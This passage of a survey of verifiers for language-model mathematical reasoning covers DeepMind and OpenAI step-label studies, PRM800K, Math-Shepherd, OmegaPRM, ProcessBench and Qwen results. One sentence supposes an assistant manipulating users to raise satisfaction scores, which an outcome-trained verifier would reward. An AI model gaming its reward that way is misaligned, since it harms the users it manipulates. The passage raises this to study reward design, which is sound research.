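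Later researchers sorted such mistakes by how much they matter. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) separates harmless slips, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the problem asks only for |x|, from "miracle steps", where the right expression appears without a derivation after confused reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports 24 solutions with a correct answer and some error in the reasoning, but the argument for the answer failed in only two. The other errors were in side remarks, in explorations or slips that the model later repaired, or in calculations that didn't affect the conclusion. A reasoning error of 4.4% therefore doesn't mean that 4.4% of the answers were lucky guesses. The differences between selection rules are more informative than the error rates themselves, since the same pool of raters judged the solutions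 chosen by each rule.

### What the outcome verifier learned

Uesato and colleagues compared the outcome verifier's predictions on individual steps with two sets of labels, using a validation set of 162 solutions with 913 steps. The predictions matched the answer labels, the kind the verifier was trained on, 77% of the time. Surprisingly, they matched the human step labels 85% of the time, even though the verifier had not been trained on any.

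Part of this gap is unsurprising, because a verifier can't predict a mistake that comes later. Candidate 4 in the invented pencil problem goes wrong only at its third and last step, so its step labels are "correct, correct, incorrect", while its three answer labels are all "incorrect". After two correct steps, the chance of finishing correctly is high, so "correct" is the best prediction at that point. A verifier that predicts "correct, correct, incorrect" would match all three step labels but only one of the answer labels.

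That can't explain everything, because the outcome verifier's predictions were closer to the step labels than to the answer labels even on the last step alone. On that step, the two sets of labels differ only when the answer is right and an earlier step is wrong. So the outcome verifier must have rejected some solutions that answer labels count as correct.

Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model to learn than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the one given. The fall in reasoning error supports this. Every solution in that measurement has the right answer, so a verifier that checked only answers could not have ranked those with sound reasoning above the rest.

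They also warn against generalising the result, which may depend on how hard the answer is to compute without written steps and on how rarely wrong reasoning leads to the right number in mathematics. If wrong reasoning often gave right answers, answer labels would teach a verifier to approve of it. Outside mathematics, an assistant might raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them, and a verifier trained on satisfaction would score the manipulation highly.

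Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *GLoRe*, tested the finding on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their outcome verifiers classified 74% and 73% of the steps correctly on GSM8K, and 77% and 85% on the easier SVAMP problems, where guessing would score about 50%. The reference labels came from sampling continuations of each step, not from people. The effect appears in these models too, but it varies with the model and the difficulty of the task. Havrilla and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the fact that an outcome verifier estimates one particular generator's chance of success. If the generator nearly always fails at division, a problem that needs division gets a low score before the first step, and the verifier marks correct steps as wrong.

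This pessimism does little harm to reranking. When Havrilla and colleagues trained verifiers on labels for each step, accuracy on GSM8K steps rose to as much as 81%. But these verifiers judged finished solutions slightly less accurately than the outcome verifiers, and reranked slightly worse. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) extends the DeepMind finding. If a verifier is trained with a solution's score expressed as a log-likelihood ratio, the same ratio over an unfinished solution gives a step score without any step labels.

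In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that process verifiers beat outcome verifiers in mathematics, but that the two did about equally well across 14 subjects, including some far from mathematics. The DeepMind warning would lead one to expect roughly the opposite, with step labels mattering more outside mathematics, where outcomes are a poorer guide to the reasoning. The two results aren't directly comparable, because people had labelled the mathematics steps while a language model labelled the rest, and process verifiers proved particularly sensitive to noisy labels in a simulation by Lee and colleagues. The comparison also scored final answers, so it doesn't show which verifier selects better reasoning.

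### Selection compared with retraining

Uesato and colleagues also used their verifiers to train the generator further by expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. For each training problem, they sampled 96 solutions and kept the one with the highest score from the outcome verifier. They then fine-tuned the generator on the kept solutions and repeated the cycle up to five times. With the process verifier, they selected one step at a time instead. In a version without a verifier, they kept a random solution with the correct answer.

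The table gives the final-answer error in percent.

| Generator | Greedy | Majority voting | Weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.8 (outcome), 14.1 (process) |
| Retrained on correct answers | 35.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
| Retrained with outcome verifier | 31.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 |
| Retrained with process verifier | 34.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

Retraining with the outcome verifier lowers the greedy error from 41.1% to 31.2%. Reranking the original generator's samples with that verifier lowers it to 14.8%, and even a plain majority vote over those samples, at 22.3%, beats the retrained generator's single guess. However, reranking needs 96 solutions and 96 verifier scores for every new problem, while the retrained generator needs only one solution per problem after a single compute-heavy round of training. The 31.2% figure may therefore be more relevant when answers are needed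 quickly.

Combining retraining with reranking gives 12.7% error, the lowest in the study, but only 2.1 points below reranking alone with the same kind of verifier. That difference is about one and a half standard errors. Uesato and colleagues also chose the best of the five training rounds by its error on the test problems, which slightly understates the retrained generators' error. The gains from retraining and reranking overlap heavily, as one might expect, since retraining teaches the generator to write the solutions that the verifier would have picked.

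Using the outcome verifier's scores as the reward worked better than rewarding correct answers, even though the verifier predicts correct answers imperfectly. This would make sense if the verifier also responds to the steps. The effect on the reasoning was larger in a generator that started from a prompt with five worked examples, without supervised fine-tuning. Its reasoning error after reranking was 12.4% when correct answers were the reward and 5.5% when the verifier's scores were. The raters' ranges for these two figures overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

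### Declining to answer

Uesato and colleagues also had the system skip test problems when the selected solution had a low score. With the supervised generator and the process verifier, skipping 30% of the problems reduced the error on the rest to 2.7%, compared with 14.1% on the full set. Skipping half reduced it to 1.5%.

The full system makes about 186 mistakes. If it skips the 396 problems with the lowest scores, it makes about 25. The skipped problems include about 161 that it would have got wrong and 235 that it would have got right. Raising the share of skipped problems from 30% to 50% is a much worse tradeoff, because the system skips another 264 problems to avoid about 15 mistakes.

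Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that any single score over all the questions must assign a value to abstaining, and recommends comparing systems that answer the same share of questions. (Work on abstention calls this share "coverage", which is unrelated to pass@n.) By that standard, the 2.7% error rate is comparable only with those of other systems that answer 70% of the problems.

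Uesato and colleagues found that when the system skipped 30% of problems, the error fell by a factor of about five for the supervised generator, with either verifier, but only by a factor of about three for the generator that had learned from five examples and correct answers. That generator also made more reasoning errors. They suggest that a verifier's score is a better guide to confidence when correct answers usually come with correct steps, but say the effect needs further investigation.

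## OpenAI's process verifier on competition problems (2023)

On GSM8K, DeepMind's process and outcome verifiers differed by about nine problems. Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on MATH with a stronger generator and about 80 times as many step labels, and the process verifier did clearly better. Because their two verifiers were trained on very different data, the team ran a second experiment with smaller models to find out how much of the lead came from the kind of label.

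The large models all started from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback. Lightman and colleagues trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. To make the generator, they then fine-tuned it for one epoch on correct solutions to MATH training problems. They intended this last stage only to make it write one step per line.

### The step labels

The labellers gave each step one of three labels. A negative step is incorrect or unreasonable. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, but doesn't bring the solution any closer. A positive step is correct and makes progress. Labellers could also use "neutral" for doubtful cases, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid, which let the researchers decide later how to count them.

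One labelled solution is an attempt to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two steps restate the goal and propose factoring both numbers, and the labeller marked both neutral. The third step factors 200,000 as 2⁵ · 10⁴, which equals 320,000, so the labeller marked it negative and stopped there. The solution continues for 13 more steps and gives the answer as 320,000, which is too large to be a factor of 200,000.

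Lightman and colleagues labelled steps only up to the first mistake, whereas Uesato and colleagues had counted every later step as incorrect. Stopping there simplifies the comparison between outcome and process supervision. Both indicate that a correct solution has no mistakes and that a wrong one has at least one, and process supervision adds only the location of the first. Stopping there also keeps the amount of labelling work similar in fields without an answer key, where a person would have to find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong.

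Labelling competition mathematics takes some expertise. In the talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said that OpenAI ended up recruiting PhD students in mathematics and physics. The work resembled a teaching assistant's but paid slightly better. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because one might have biased them towards a particular way of solving the problem. Before joining the main phase, each had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and more test questions appeared among their regular work.

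The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers produced nearly 1.1 million labels, but the training set leaves out quality checks and solutions that a labeller couldn't finish.

### Choosing which solutions to label

To make good use of labellers' time, Lightman and colleagues looked for "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which had a wrong final answer but a high score from their best process verifier so far. The verifier probably already scores solutions with obvious blunders low. If the grading script is right that a convincing solution's answer is wrong, the verifier must have misjudged at least one step, and labellers can identify which.

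OpenAI collected most of the data this way in ten rounds, retraining the verifier between rounds. Only 13.2% of the solutions labelled in those rounds were correct, compared with 85.1% in a small early phase without this selection. The data from the ten rounds still included plenty of sound reasoning, since 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct.

Human labels were too expensive for a second, unselected dataset of the same size, so Lightman and colleagues estimated the benefit of selecting solutions by simulation. They trained a small process verifier on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem. For each problem, they filled 80% of the training set with the highest-scoring wrong solutions and 20% with the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong. The large process verifier then labeled these solutions in place of people.

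Judging by the slopes of the fitted lines, selected solutions were about 2.6 times as data-efficient as solutions drawn at random, so the same accuracy would take about 38% as many labelled solutions. In his talk, Lightman described the improvement in accuracy as "a little bit better, but not a lot better". The largest selected set fell slightly below the trend, perhaps because choosing 200 solutions out of 1,000 is no longer very selective.

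Unlike the real data collection for PRM800K, the simulation did not retrain the small selecting verifier between rounds. Lightman and colleagues tried retraining it, but training became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting verifiers were no better. The 2.6 figure therefore applies to a single round of selection with machine labels, and nobody measured the gain from the ten rounds with human labels.

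### Why only 500 test problems remained

As the project grew, labellers were seeing many solutions to the same problems, and Lightman and colleagues worried that the verifier would overfit to the 7,500 MATH training problems. They moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set and tested on the other 500, which they had chosen uniformly at random. The 500 have about the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels as the full test set.

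Testing on 500 problems instead of the full 5,000 made the margin of error about three times as large. Anyone who trains on all of PRM800K also has only these 500 MATH problems left to test on. Later researchers adopted them as a separate benchmark, usually called MATH500 or MATH-500. For example, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used them in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* to test verifiers trained only on the easier MATH problems.

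### From step scores to one score

After the last token of each step, the process verifier predicts whether the label is positive, neutral or negative. To get one score per solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities. With $p_t$ for the probability that step t is positive or neutral, the score of a solution with T steps is

$$s = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Multiplying the step predictions doesn't require mistakes at different steps to be independent. Because labelling stops at the first mistake, the verifier trains only on steps that follow correct ones. Its prediction for step t therefore estimates the chance that this step is correct given that all the earlier ones were, and the product of those conditional chances is the chance that every step is correct.

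An alternative is to take the lowest step score, on the principle that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. Here are three invented solutions to one problem:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.95, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.97 for each of 12 steps | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.99, 0.99, 0.60, 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Both rules rank C last because of its doubtful third step. The product ranks A first, and the minimum ranks B first. Every step in B scores at least as high as three of the four steps in A, but B has 12 steps, and the product of 12 scores of 0.97 is only 0.69.

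Lightman and colleagues mention this slight bias against solutions with more steps. The bias is partly justified, since a longer argument can go wrong in more places. But a verifier that never gives a step more than 0.99 could score a flawless 30-step solution no higher than 0.74, while the same reasoning written in ten longer steps could score up to 0.90.

In practice the choice of rule made little difference. The table shows accuracy on the 500 problems when the process verifier chose among 1,860 candidates.

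| Treatment of neutral steps | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Counted as incorrect | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst results from the four rules are four problems apart. Lightman and colleagues reported the best, 78.2%, as their main result. This figure may be slightly optimistic because they compared the rules on the test problems.

Two rules can also have similar accuracy while selecting different solutions. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product with the geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product and so removes the penalty for length. With a process verifier from Alibaba's Qwen team and 32 candidates per problem, the two rules selected different solutions on 216 of the 500 MATH problems. The product selected a solution with the correct answer on 372 problems, and the geometric mean did so on 369. On 149 of the 216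 problems where the selections differed, both solutions had the correct answer.

The product and the minimum make sense for labels that describe whether a step is correct. But many later verifiers were trained on Monte Carlo step labels, which record how often sampled continuations from a step reach the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that such a label estimates future success, not the correctness of the current step. Suppose a correct solution to a hard problem has scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0, because the generator usually fails from the early steps but usually succeeds once the hard part is done. The product is only 0.07, even though the last score is 1.0. The minimum, 0.2, would rank the solution below a wrong one whose scores all stayed around 0.3.

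This probably explains why later experiments favoured other rules. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reports that, with graded Monte Carlo labels, the last step's score alone worked better than the product or the minimum. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) also found the product and the minimum weak with machine-made labels, and got much better results from rules that emphasise high scores, such as the maximum or the sum of log-odds. The minimum did well when the scores described the validity of steps. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), it beat the arithmetic and geometric means by a large margin, and counting neutral steps as valid was consistently better than counting them as invalid.

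### Choosing among 1,860 candidates

Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions for each test problem and discarded any that hadn't reached an answer within 1,024 tokens, which left fewer for some problems. They report that the process verifier picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome verifier and 69.6% for majority voting over the same candidates.

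The process verifier selected correct answers to 391 of the 500 problems, compared with 362 for the outcome verifier and 348 for voting. The process verifier's lead of 29 problems over the outcome verifier is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two had failed independently, they would have disagreed on about 187 problems, and a 29-problem difference would be slightly more than two standard errors. They probably failed on many of the same hard problems, which would make the evidence stronger. The outcome verifier's lead of 14 problems over voting is much less certain, and would be convincing only if the two methods had disagreed on no more than about 50 problems. Lightman said that the outcome verifier was "not that much better" than voting.

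The process verifier outperformed both alternatives at every number of candidates, and its lead widened as the number grew. A larger pool is more likely to contain a rare correct solution, but it also contains more wrong ones that look right, so a verifier that can tell them apart helps more. One test problem is to evaluate tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The generator solves it about once in a thousand attempts, so a pool of 1,860 should contain about two correct solutions, almost certainly too few to win a majority vote. The process verifier gave its highest score to a correct solution, which applies a long series of trigonometric identities to reach −√3.

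A process verifier's advantage over voting depends on more than its training labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a verifier on PRM800K and used it to choose among eight solutions from a newer generator. This scored 86.9% on MATH, no better than the 87.1% from voting.

### Separating the labels from the data

The large verifiers differ in their training solutions as well as their labels. Lightman and colleagues trained the outcome verifier with Cobbe and colleagues' token-level recipe, using 100 randomly sampled solutions per training problem. This training set was about ten times as large as PRM800K, the process verifier's training set, and shared no solutions with it. Researchers had chosen most of the PRM800K solutions because they were hard to judge.

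Training both on PRM800K wouldn't have been fair either. Only 14.2% of its solutions are correct, so an outcome verifier could do well in training by labeling nearly every solution incorrect. Lightman and colleagues tried adding random solutions to balance the data, but this didn't improve on their existing outcome verifier. They describe each large verifier as their best attempt with its kind of supervision, so the 5.8-point gap reflects the difference between two complete training recipes.

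To compare the labels alone, they turned to models similar in design to GPT-4 but pretrained with roughly 200 times less computation. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and the large process verifier took over the job of the human labellers. Small verifiers then trained on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- step labels from the large verifier, up to the first incorrect step
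- one label per solution from the large verifier, "correct" only if it accepted every step
- one label per solution from checking the final answer

Suppose a solution contains a mistake in its third step but still ends with the right answer. The answer check labels it correct. If the large verifier detects the mistake, it labels the solution incorrect and the steps "correct, correct, incorrect". The large verifier was slightly too likely to label steps correct, so Lightman and colleagues treated a step as incorrect whenever the verifier gave "negative" a probability above 20%.

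When choosing among 500 candidate solutions, verifiers trained on step labels were the most accurate at every training set size. Verifiers trained on the large verifier's solution labels came next, noticeably ahead of those trained with answer checking. All were trained on the same solutions, so the differences come from the labels. Answer checking does worse than the large verifier's solution labels because it rewards solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and solution labels do worse than step labels because they don't show where the mistake is.

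Lightman and colleagues attribute the second part to credit assignment, which means working out which part of a solution made it fail. On a hard problem, nearly every solution contains a mistake, so the verifier learns very little from a label that only marks another one wrong. Step labels can mark the first six steps as fine and the seventh as wrong.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" treats the large verifier's solution labels as the more relevant baseline, on the grounds that MATH probably has more spurious solutions than other domains. But for someone choosing how to train a verifier for MATH, answer checking is the realistic alternative. The experiment gave every verifier the same number of solutions, while in practice answer checking could label many times more for the price of one round of human labelling. Lightman said that the part of process supervision's advantage due to more detailed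 feedback might disappear with a lot more data.

The small-scale results may also reconcile the OpenAI and DeepMind findings. In the small models, a verifier trained on a few solutions with step labels did about as well as one trained on many solutions with outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues made a similar comparison, and PRM800K has 48 times as many solutions with step labels as their dataset. Lightman and colleagues conclude that the two studies agree and that step labels work better than outcome labels once there are enough of them. The advantage also appeared in their small models, so it doesn't require a generator as strong as GPT-4. But Lightman and colleagues ran no experiment on GSM8K, and step labels may still matter less on easy problems, even in large numbers.

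AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" when a safer method makes a model less capable, which gives developers a reason to avoid it. Lightman and colleagues think that supervising steps is safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, not just the result. In their experiments it also gave higher accuracy, which they call a negative alignment tax. However, the experiments only reranked solutions, so they don't show what happens to a generator's reasoning when step scores become its training reward. In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI added that nobody knew how far the results would apply outside mathematics.

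### Fresh exam questions

MATH problems appear on many websites. Lightman and colleagues filtered their mathematical training text for matches, but they couldn't rule out that GPT-4 had seen some of the test problems. They expected any such exposure to affect all the selection methods equally. As a further check, they collected questions from recent AP exams, which American high-school students take in college-level courses, and from the AMC 10 and 12, which are national mathematics competitions. These exams had come out after OpenAI assembled GPT-4's pretraining data. The paper's text gives the number of questions as 224, but its table adds up to 234. Each method chose among 100 candidates.

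| Exam | Questions | Outcome verifier | Process verifier | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The process verifier scored highest on every exam, including chemistry and physics, which it was not trained on. Lightman and colleagues describe the results as similar to those on MATH, and the overall scores do rank the methods in the same order. However, the outcome verifier scored lower than majority voting on all three AP exams, with about 72% against about 77% over their 150 questions combined. It beat voting overall only because it led by 16 percentage points on the AMC.

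The outcome verifier may have done better relative to voting on the AMC than on the AP exams because it was trained on MATH, which also consists of competition problems. Another possible reason is that voting was already strong on the AP exams, so a verifier had more correct answers to replace with wrong ones, while on the AMC the most common answer was right only a third of the time. The samples are too small to confirm either explanation. On the AP exams, the outcome verifier got about nine fewer questions right than voting, and the process verifier got about ten more.

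### Easy and hard problems

Lightman and colleagues also divided the MATH problems into fifths by how often the generator solved them. The process verifier beat the outcome verifier in every fifth. Drawing more candidates helped most on the hardest problems, where a small pool may contain no correct solution.

On the easiest fifth of problems, the outcome verifier's accuracy fell slightly as the number of candidates grew. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar decline beyond 400 candidates, and Lightman and colleagues also attributed theirs to adversarial solutions. If the generator solves a problem 95% of the time, a pool of 1,860 candidates contains about 93 wrong solutions, and the verifier fails if it scores any of them above all the correct ones. The process verifier's accuracy did not decline on the same candidates.

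### Mistakes that the process verifier missed

The process verifier can still give a high score to a wrong solution. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball from his bag to hers. The solver must find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents.

The generator's solution correctly counts 5 × 6 = 30 ways for the two moves to happen. It then counts only five favourable ways, one for each colour that Alice and Bob could exchange, which gives 5/30, or 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour she gave him, and he can return either one, so there are ten favourable ways and the answer is 1/3. The verifier accepted the faulty step, which sounds reasonable if the reader doesn't track the contents of Bob's bag.

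Lightman and colleagues show three more wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. One, converting 31/11111 to a decimal, omits the two zeros before the digits 279, so it gives the length of the repeating part as three instead of five. Another gives the period of a sequence as 12 terms, although its own list of terms returns to the starting value at the eleventh.

In the remaining example, the solution makes an ordinary algebra mistake, subtracting 12x from the left side of an equation but not from the right. This is a little surprising, because Lightman said the verifier was very good at catching calculation errors. He gave this as part of the reason why giving the generator tools such as a calculator had not raised accuracy above 78%, since the verifier could usually find a candidate without arithmetic errors among the many generated.

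## Step labels made by machine, and the tests in which voting won

OpenAI paid people with advanced training in mathematics for about 800,000 step labels. Few other groups could afford that, so researchers looked for ways to label steps using only problems and their final answers. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a language model finish each partial solution several times and recorded whether it reached the right answer. Verifiers trained on these labels beat majority voting, but when Alibaba's Qwen team repeated the method in 2025 with more data and a stronger generator, its verifiers did worse than voting.

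### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, a program cuts the solution off after that step and gives the problem and the partial solution to a language model, the completer, which writes N continuations. The program compares the final answer of each continuation, $a_j$, with the reference answer, $a^*$. The result is a Monte Carlo step label, named after the general practice of estimating a quantity by random sampling. A hard label is 1 if any continuation reached the right answer, and a soft label is the share that did:

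$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for some } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

In the invented pencil problem, the teacher needs 30 pencils, a pack of 12 costs 3 dollars, and the correct change from 20 dollars is 11 dollars. Suppose candidate 1 has four steps and the completer writes four continuations from each of the first three.

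| Step | Continuations that reach 11 | Soft label | Hard label | A person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 30 pencils make 2.5 packs | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1 | Correct |
| 2. So she buys two packs | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 1 | Incorrect |
| 3. Two packs cost 6 dollars | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | None (after the first mistake) |
| 4. Her change is 14 dollars | Solution is finished | 0 | 0 | None |

One continuation after step 2 goes back and adds a third pack, so the hard label for that step is 1 and the mistake appears to be in step 3. Step 4 is the last step, so its label is the result of checking the final answer.

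Errors like the one at step 2 become more common with more continuations. If the completer recovers from a wrong step with probability q, the hard label for that step is "correct" with probability $1-(1-q)^N$. For q = 10%, that is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. Hard problems produce the opposite error. If the completer succeeds from a correct step 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail in 66% of cases, and the step is labeled "incorrect".

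Wang, Li and colleagues checked their labels against 160 GSM8K steps they had labelled by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. More continuations made the hard labels less accurate, probably because the completer had more chances to recover from a wrong step, while the soft labels moved closer to the human ones. A 13-billion-parameter completer reached 85.0%, compared with 75.0% for the string-matching rule that DeepMind had also tried.

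Labels became much worse when Wang, Li and colleagues removed the questions behind the 160 steps from the completer's training data, and they concluded that a completer should learn the questions in advance. The check also covers only grade-school problems. The completer fails more often on MATH, so a larger share of sound steps there would probably get the wrong label.

### Math-Shepherd against voting

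To build the training set, Wang, Li and colleagues had models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each write 15 solutions to every training problem. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. A 7-billion-parameter completer then wrote eight continuations from each step. The verifiers were a 70-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and a 34-billion-parameter model for MATH. Soft and hard labels produced about equally good verifiers, so the main experiments use hard labels, which fit into ordinary language-model training. A solution's score is its lowest step score.

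The table gives percentage accuracy with 256 candidates per problem. MATH here means the 500 problems that OpenAI had kept for testing.

| Benchmark | Generator | Majority voting | Outcome verifier | Process verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | LLaMA2-70B | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| GSM8K | LLemma-34B | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-67B | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| MATH | LLaMA2-70B | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
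| MATH | LLemma-34B | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| MATH | DeepSeek-67B | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

The process verifier came first in all six comparisons. On GSM8K, an outcome verifier already gave most of the improvement over voting, which fits DeepMind's finding that the two kinds of verifier were nearly level there. On MATH, the outcome verifier was slightly worse than voting for two of the three generators. The process verifier's lead over voting on MATH ranged from 5.1 points down to 1.6, and a lead of 1.6 points is only eight problems. (The paper's headline result for DeepSeek-67B on MATH, 48.1%, comes from weighted voting.)

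These were very good results for open models in 2023. The verifier also beat one trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset, when both chose among LLaMA2-70B's solutions to MATH problems. That doesn't show that machine labels are more accurate than human ones, because the datasets differed in other ways. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that their dataset was four times as large, and that the PRM800K solutions came from GPT-4, whose solutions differ from those of the open generators.

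One example from a Hungarian school-leaving exam shows both the strength and the weakness of the labels. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The task is to find the 13th term, which is −18. The outcome verifier gave 0.84 to a solution that ends in −8 and 0.73 to one that ends in −18. The process verifier ranked them correctly, with scores as low as 0.38 for steps in the wrong solution. But the solution it chose, as printed in the paper, gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the common difference, instead of 108 + 15d. The process verifier gave this step 0.85. The error doesn't affect the answer, because the two sums differ only by the seventh term, which must be zero. A completer could easily reach −18 from there, so the step would probably get a correct Monte Carlo label.

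In two other experiments, voting beat the verifier. In one, a small verifier choosing among a large generator's solutions did worse than a vote on the same solutions. In the other, Wang, Li and colleagues improved a 7-billion-parameter generator, Mistral-7B, by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the process verifier led voting on MATH by 37.3% to 35.1%. Afterwards, voting led by 42.3% to 41.1%. Wang, Li and colleagues suspected that the verifier was no longer good enough for the improved generator. Voting's lead amounted to only six problems and did not appear on GSM8K, so it was weak evidence at the time, but the Qwen team later found the same problem on a larger scale.

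### A cheaper search for the first mistake

Sampling eight continuations from every step takes a lot of computation. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced it with OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find the first mistake in a wrong solution. It samples continuations from the middle. If any of them reaches the right answer, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second half; otherwise it searches the first half. For a solution with eight steps, this takes three rounds, or 24 continuations, while testing every step takes 64. OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations in a tree so that later searches can start from them. It favours wrong solutions that branch off where the completer usually succeeds, much as OpenAI had favoured convincing wrong answers. With the same computation, it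 produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from testing every step.

Luo and colleagues report that weighted voting over 64 candidates with their verifier raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro on the 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. A plain vote over 64 candidates scored 67.2%, so the verifier accounted for 2.2 of the 18.4 points gained, or 11 problems. Weighted voting scored 67.6% with a verifier trained on PRM800K and 67.2%, the same as the plain vote, with one trained on the Math-Shepherd data.

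### A test of finding the wrong step

Best-of-n accuracy depends on the generator as well as the verifier, and it doesn't show whether the verifier can identify which step is wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this ability directly. The benchmark contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, a verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none.

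One of the solutions is to a problem that asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The first two steps correctly reduce 568° to 208°. The third claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, so the correct response is to mark that step.

Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics provided the reference labels. Unlike OpenAI's labellers, they could see a reference solution, because even doctoral students hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. Three annotators had to agree on each label, and if the first three didn't, up to two more joined. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five annotators agreed or because of other inconsistencies. The benchmark may therefore lack some of the solutions that are hardest to judge.

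The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,A_{\text{flawed}}\,A_{\text{sound}}}{A_{\text{flawed}} + A_{\text{sound}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{flawed}}$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the exact first mistake, and $A_{\text{sound}}$ is the share of flawless solutions that it accepts in full. A verifier that accepts everything scores 100% on flawless solutions but has an F1 of zero. A verifier that finds 48.0% of the first mistakes and accepts 90.1% of the flawless solutions has an F1 of 62.6.

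Among annotated solutions with the right final answer, the share with at least one wrong step rose with difficulty, from 3.5% on GSM8K to 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. "Wrong" here includes a missing condition or justification, so many of these solutions may be incomplete arguments or contain slips that the generator later corrected. The increase still matters for Monte Carlo labels, which treat any continuation with the right answer as evidence that the step before it was correct.

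### The Qwen team's first verifiers

Zhang and colleagues, also at Alibaba, first followed the Math-Shepherd recipe on a larger scale. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers and had their own mathematics models write six to eight solutions to each, then eight continuations from every step. They trained one 7-billion-parameter verifier on hard labels, one on soft labels and, for comparison, one on PRM800K.

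Each verifier then chose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench, and exam and university-level questions. Coverage averaged 74.7%, and majority voting, which needs no training, averaged 66.2%. All three verifiers scored lower than voting, with 65.5% for hard labels, 64.9% for PRM800K and 64.4% for soft labels.

On GSM8K and MATH, the verifiers scored within a percentage point of voting. They trailed voting by the most on MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, and on the scientific problems of Minerva Math. Voting scored 73.8% on MMLU STEM, and the best of the three verifiers scored 71.6%. DeepMind's verifiers had similarly lost nearly all their advantage over voting in 2022 when tested on problems unlike their training data.

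The verifiers ranked differently on ProcessBench. The verifier trained on PRM800K had an average F1 of 56.5, while both verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels had 40.2. To find out whether the labels were responsible, Zhang and colleagues labelled the steps of the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, with continuations and by prompting a 72-billion-parameter language model to judge each step. They also included the original Math-Shepherd data in the comparison.

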